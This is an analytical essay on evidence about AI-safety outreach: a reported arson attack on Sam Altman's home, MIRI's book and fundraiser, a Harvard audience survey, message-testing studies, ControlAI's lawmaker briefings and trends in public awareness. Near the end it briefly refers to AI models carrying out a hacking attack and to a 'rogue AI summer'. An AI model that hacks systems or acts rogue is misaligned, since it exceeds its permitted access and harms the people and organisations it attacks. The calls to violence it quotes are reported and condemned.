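Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction, and a Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and others in the industry blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers".

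PauseAI, a protest group whose public chat the suspect had used, condemned the attack and all violence. Within two days, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, for shooting at the house. Anger at rich executives predates videos about superintelligence, and strangers on Instagram and Reddit cheered the attack much as others had cheered the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024.

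The message may still be partly responsible. Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone can reason their way to violence, and a title that leaves out the conditions gives them fewer reasons to doubt that conclusion. One suspect is too few to estimate how often this will happen. Transformer's reporter compared AI with climate change, where decades of talk about catastrophe have led to few attacks on oil executives. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but climate campaigners don't say that everyone will die soon after one company finishes a product.

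She also suggested that political organising gives frightened people something better to do. But Moreno-Gama had already found an organisation, and reportedly posted 34 messages in its chat over a couple of years. Posting in a chat room may not be enough of an outlet for that fear.

The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a television producer who had become alarmed about AI after reading Yudkowsky's TIME article, to direct its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips circulated of him saying on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by marching to the labs and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. An ordinary press officer would have cut the remark without harming anyone's understanding of AI.

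## What outreach has been shown to achieve

AI safety groups usually report what they did, such as how many people watched a video or how many legislators they briefed. A donor deciding whether to pay for more needs to know what changed. Suppose a million people watch a video about extinction. If 50,000 of them come away thinking it more likely, and 2,000 of those care enough to let it decide their vote, the video has changed beliefs and priorities, but it may still have had no effect on policy. Campaigners have plenty of figures on how many people they reach and a few decent studies of beliefs and priorities, but very little evidence about their effect on policy.

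### Views, emails and money

Even views are hard to count accurately. For some channels, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* assumed that people watch a third of each video. A creator replied that people watched about 12 percent of his most popular podcasts. He also pointed out that the estimate credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with all 17 million views of the institute's channel. He put the podcast's own total at about 1 million, with most of the other views going to films about killer robots and nuclear war. If both corrections applied to that podcast, the estimate overstated its viewing time nearly fiftyfold.

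A video can reach a large audience without getting many viewers to act. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives about AI, using a tool made by ControlAI. According to *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. At that rate, ControlAI's collaboration with the channel Rational Animations, which got 1.4 million views, would have produced 35,000 emails. The post's writer got the impression from people at the two organisations that it produced far fewer than 2,000. Asking for one specific thing seems to have mattered more than the size of the audience, though nobody knows what the representatives did with the emails.

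MIRI's largest outreach effort was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) reported the results in an appeal for donations. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares got millions of views. Reviewers were polarised, but people as different as Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it. These results are evidence of reach. The evidence that the book changed beliefs is more anecdotal. MIRI's staff had the impression that friends and strangers had become more aware of the danger. MIRI also reported that its meetings with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. Politicians tend to be polite to authors, so they may have overstated its influence. MIRI itself thought it was too early to assess the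 book's impact with confidence, and planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

The appeal was MIRI's first fundraiser in six years. It sought $4.4 million from donors and a $1.6 million matching grant, for a total of $6 million. MIRI raised "just over $1.8M" and secured the whole match. Donors had to give $1.6 million to release the grant, so the $1.8 million must be their money alone. The total was therefore about $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target, and donors gave about 41 percent of their $4.4 million goal.

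The bestseller did not bring in as much money as MIRI wanted, even in the months when the book was getting the most attention. MIRI may still have raised more than it would have without the book. It already expected to have $10 million in reserve, more than a year's spending, so donors may have thought other groups needed the money more. Many of its past supporters had funded technical research, and MIRI didn't know whether they would also fund communications. MIRI reported some further generous donations in its summer 2026 newsletter. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

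### An evening at Harvard

MIRI has better evidence of changed beliefs, which comes from a single event. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him on stage. They surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

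Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then spent 35 minutes drawing out his arguments and raising objections, including that training on human text might make AI easier to align with human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of roughly 180 people there, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and 89 people's answers could be matched across both.

For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer was 40 to 60 percent before the event and 60 to 80 percent after it. Kestin and Soares report these as 50 and 70 percent, the midpoints.

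The average rose much less than the median, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. The median moved by 20 points because the middle respondent crossed from one range into the next, which can happen when only a few people change their minds.

Respondents also said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. Respondents also became slightly more confident in their probability estimates.

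Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but call the result tentative. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

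The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the 70 percent figure doesn't show what the public thinks. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption of unimpeded development, their median was 5 percent. The 96 percent figure also doesn't measure how persuasive Soares was, because nearly everyone who agreed afterwards had agreed beforehand.

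The survey also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to Soares for an hour and could tell which answer he hoped for. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. That rules out chance as the explanation for 29 rises and 6 falls, but it doesn't rule out social pressure. The results don't show whether the change lasted a month. Kestin and Soares treat the rise in confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but an audience persuaded by a bad argument would probably become more confident too.

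Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the survey. He and Kestin set out most of these limits in the paper, but its abstract gives the medians and leaves out the smaller change in the average. MIRI later told its supporters that the talk "made waves, according to a survey", in a sentence that mentions neither the limits nor Soares's part in the survey. University press releases dropped caveats from research papers in much the same way.

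### What short messages do to beliefs

A much smaller project shows why the wording of the question matters. For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79 percent said they became more concerned. The whole survey took them three minutes on average. But Wilson had asked whether the text affected their concern, which encourages people to say yes out of politeness. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares instead compared each person's answers before and after, and only 33 percent had raised their estimate of the risk. The audiences were too different for a close comparison, and 20 of Wilson's readers were his friends and relatives.

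Wilson assigned the texts at random, so he could compare them fairly. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, and a text about how AI interprets its goals scored lowest. With only 25 readers for each text, the differences could easily be due to chance. If the true differences were as large as the measured ones, he would have needed about 200 readers in all to have a good chance of confirming them.

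The best evidence on belief comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI destroying humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

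The doomsday headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings on a five-point scale rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People still thought present harms, such as misinformation and job losses, were more likely than catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, the complaint Gebru and her co-authors made about the pause letter. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

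Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are about individual worry, and a person can worry about two things at once. Institutions' agendas are more limited. If a parliamentary committee has time for four hearings and gives one to superintelligence, it has one fewer for discrimination in hiring, even if every member cares about discrimination as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

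### Believing in a danger without acting on it

People can think a disaster is fairly likely and still not worry about it much. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 22 percent of American adults considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, yet fewer than 10 percent worried a lot about AI in everyday life. In 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents rated AI the least serious of the present-day problems listed, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*.

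Seismic's staff then tested which messages might get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

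This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the top message would get anyone to sign a petition, or whether the bottom one would fail to. The result for a theme also depends heavily on its three sentences. One odd line about AI as a therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in their own results.

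They explain the poor result by saying that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers far from their own experience. The message test didn't examine any of these explanations. The first relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. A large multi-laboratory replication published in 2022 failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known effects.

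Extinction came last as a call to action in this test, but that also doesn't show that the public worries about it least. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, roughly the same share as worry about its effects on jobs (57 percent) and relationships (60 percent). Extinction's last place is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against David Sacks's theory that doomers created the public's dislike of AI.

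Other survey results also depend on exactly what people are answering. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports a study of 16 concerns, based on data from October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out, and most of the others scored about the same. When scores are that close, a low rank may mean very little. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked 3,718 AI researchers what worried them most. Only 3 percent mentioned existential risk, but a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future AI, which many safety groups would count as the same worry.

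The message test gives campaigners who care mostly about extinction a reason to talk about children and jobs. Habryka accused ControlAI of doing this with deepfakes. MIRI now does something similar, but is open about it. In 2026 it started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots. MIRI told its supporters it hoped that readers who came for those subjects would become more willing to consider its view of the long-term risks. The writers are supposed to give their honest opinions on each subject, so the service should still be useful to readers who care only about privacy.

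### Briefing legislators

In February 2026, Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign. The campaign calls for binding regulation and explicitly mentions both extinction and superintelligence. The House of Lords had also held two debates on superintelligence.

The head of CeSIA said he was impressed, but a critic on LessWrong was not. The critic argued that the number of briefings shows how much ControlAI did, not whether the briefings worked. He also said that signing a statement is very easy for a politician, and that the Lords have limited power and debate five to ten subjects every working day. He would have been persuaded if many of the briefed lawmakers had made the danger of an AI takeover one of their main issues, but he didn't see that happening.

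They were partly judging different claims. The 112 supporters are good evidence against the advice of experts who had warned ControlAI not to mention extinction to politicians. They don't show that its approach works better than quieter ones, because Alfour gave no measure of what the quieter groups achieved. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are also likely to be more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation.

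ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings fairly cheaply. It could list 300 lawmakers it hasn't contacted, randomly choose 150 to approach first, and count how many in each half raise the subject in Parliament over the next six months. Parliament publishes its debates and written questions, so ControlAI wouldn't need to survey the lawmakers. If 30 of those approached and 12 of the others raised the subject, ControlAI could credit its briefings with prompting about 18 lawmakers to do so. Raising the subject falls short of changing the law, but it takes more effort than a signature.

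MIRI's newsletter highlighted a forum on the existential threat of AI that US Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in April 2026. Sanders supports an international agreement, but he told his audience that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". Winning over one senator, or even most voters, may not be enough. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions. After accounting for what wealthy people and organised interests wanted, they found that the preferences of average citizens seemed to make almost no difference to policy. Other researchers dispute this and find that opinion matters more when the public cares strongly about the subject.

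Officials may matter more than voters, and there is some evidence about what specialists close to them think. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey in which a majority of American national security professionals thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI. MIRI has been trying to reach such people since 2024. But a single survey can't show that their views have changed, and the Future of Life Institute supported the work.

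### Does advocacy cost researchers their credibility?

Many scientists avoid taking sides in public because they expect people to trust them less afterwards. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment that tested this expectation on 1,235 Americans. Everyone read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a post by him. In the mildest he reported a research finding. In three others he described the risks of climate change, weighed the arguments for different policies, or urged people to act without naming a policy. In the fifth he called for limits on emissions from coal plants, and in the sixth for more nuclear power plants.

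In one experiment, readers trusted a scientist about as much when he called for action on climate change, or for limits on coal, as when he only reported a finding. His credibility fell only when he advocated nuclear power, so the policy he chose seems to have mattered more than whether he advocated one. The experiment had about 200 readers for each version of his statement, however, so it could have missed a small loss of trust.

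Openly partisan advocacy can do more harm. In 2023 Floyd Zhang published an experiment in which he told some of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its articles on Covid vaccines. They also lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and the endorsement had little effect on anyone's view of the candidates.

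People don't seem to object to advocacy in principle. In a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues found that only 23 percent thought scientists should refrain from advocating particular policies.

These studies are fairly encouraging for AI safety groups, as long as AI does not become a partisan issue. Travis M. reports that political alignment had no significant effect on how concerned Americans were about AI. If one party takes up AI safety, a group that endorses that party's bill could lose the other party's trust, much as *Nature* did. None of the experiments involved a group whose income depends on the danger it warns about, and legislators or other experts may judge such a group more harshly than survey respondents judge an invented professor.

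Losing little credibility by campaigning also has a disadvantage. The debaters who argued for a randomly assigned side became biased towards it, and a researcher who campaigns for years may become biased too. If her audience trusts her as much as before, it isn't allowing for that bias, and she has less reason to guard against it.

### Who gets the credit for 2026?

Public awareness of extinction risk from AI rose during 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of people who name AI, robots or computers when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The question doesn't mention AI. The share was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the latest survey.

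Each survey had about 300 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and some of them clearly didn't take the question seriously. The Observatory doesn't think the 34 percent means much on its own. The rise is more informative, because the method stayed the same. Allowing for sampling error, awareness probably increased by between 3 and 17 percentage points after December. But naming AI on such a list doesn't mean someone wants a law. When the figure was 24 percent, the Observatory judged in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that most people were still unlikely to support regulation aimed specifically at extinction.

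AI safety groups spent more on publicity in 2026 than before, but AI itself was in the news for most of the year, so their work may not explain the rise in awareness. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials, and OpenAI disclosed its models' hacking attack in July, while the creators in Berkeley were posting every day. The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" caused the rise. The earlier figures don't suggest that publicity alone has a large effect. Awareness rose by only 3 points between April 2023 and April 2024, a period in which the Center for AI Safety released its statement and Britain held its summit, and that rise could be sampling error.

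Trippenbach and colleagues noticed something similar in internet search data. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the pause letter and the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

Comparisons between countries don't settle it either. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank working with Seismic, found in June 2026 that Swedes were gloomier about AI's effects than people in the five countries surveyed a year earlier. That might be because Swedes differ from people in those countries, or because people in general had become gloomier over the year.

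The effects of campaigns and incidents may also depend on each other. The head of CeSIA thinks officials recognise a warning only if they already understand the danger, and the same may be true of voters. A video that changed nobody's mind in March could then affect how its viewers interpret a hacking story in July. In that case, it wouldn't make sense to divide the rise between campaigns and events.

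A funder could still measure what a campaign adds by running it in some places and not in others. Suppose it advertises in 20 randomly chosen American cities but not in another 20. If awareness rises from 24 to 36 percent in the first group and from 24 to 34 percent in the second, the advertisements added 2 points, including any effect they had by helping people understand the news. A group that surveyed only the cities where it advertised would credit the campaign with all 12 points. To detect a 2-point difference reliably, the funder would need to survey about 9,000 people in each group of cities, and more if opinion varies a lot from city to city.
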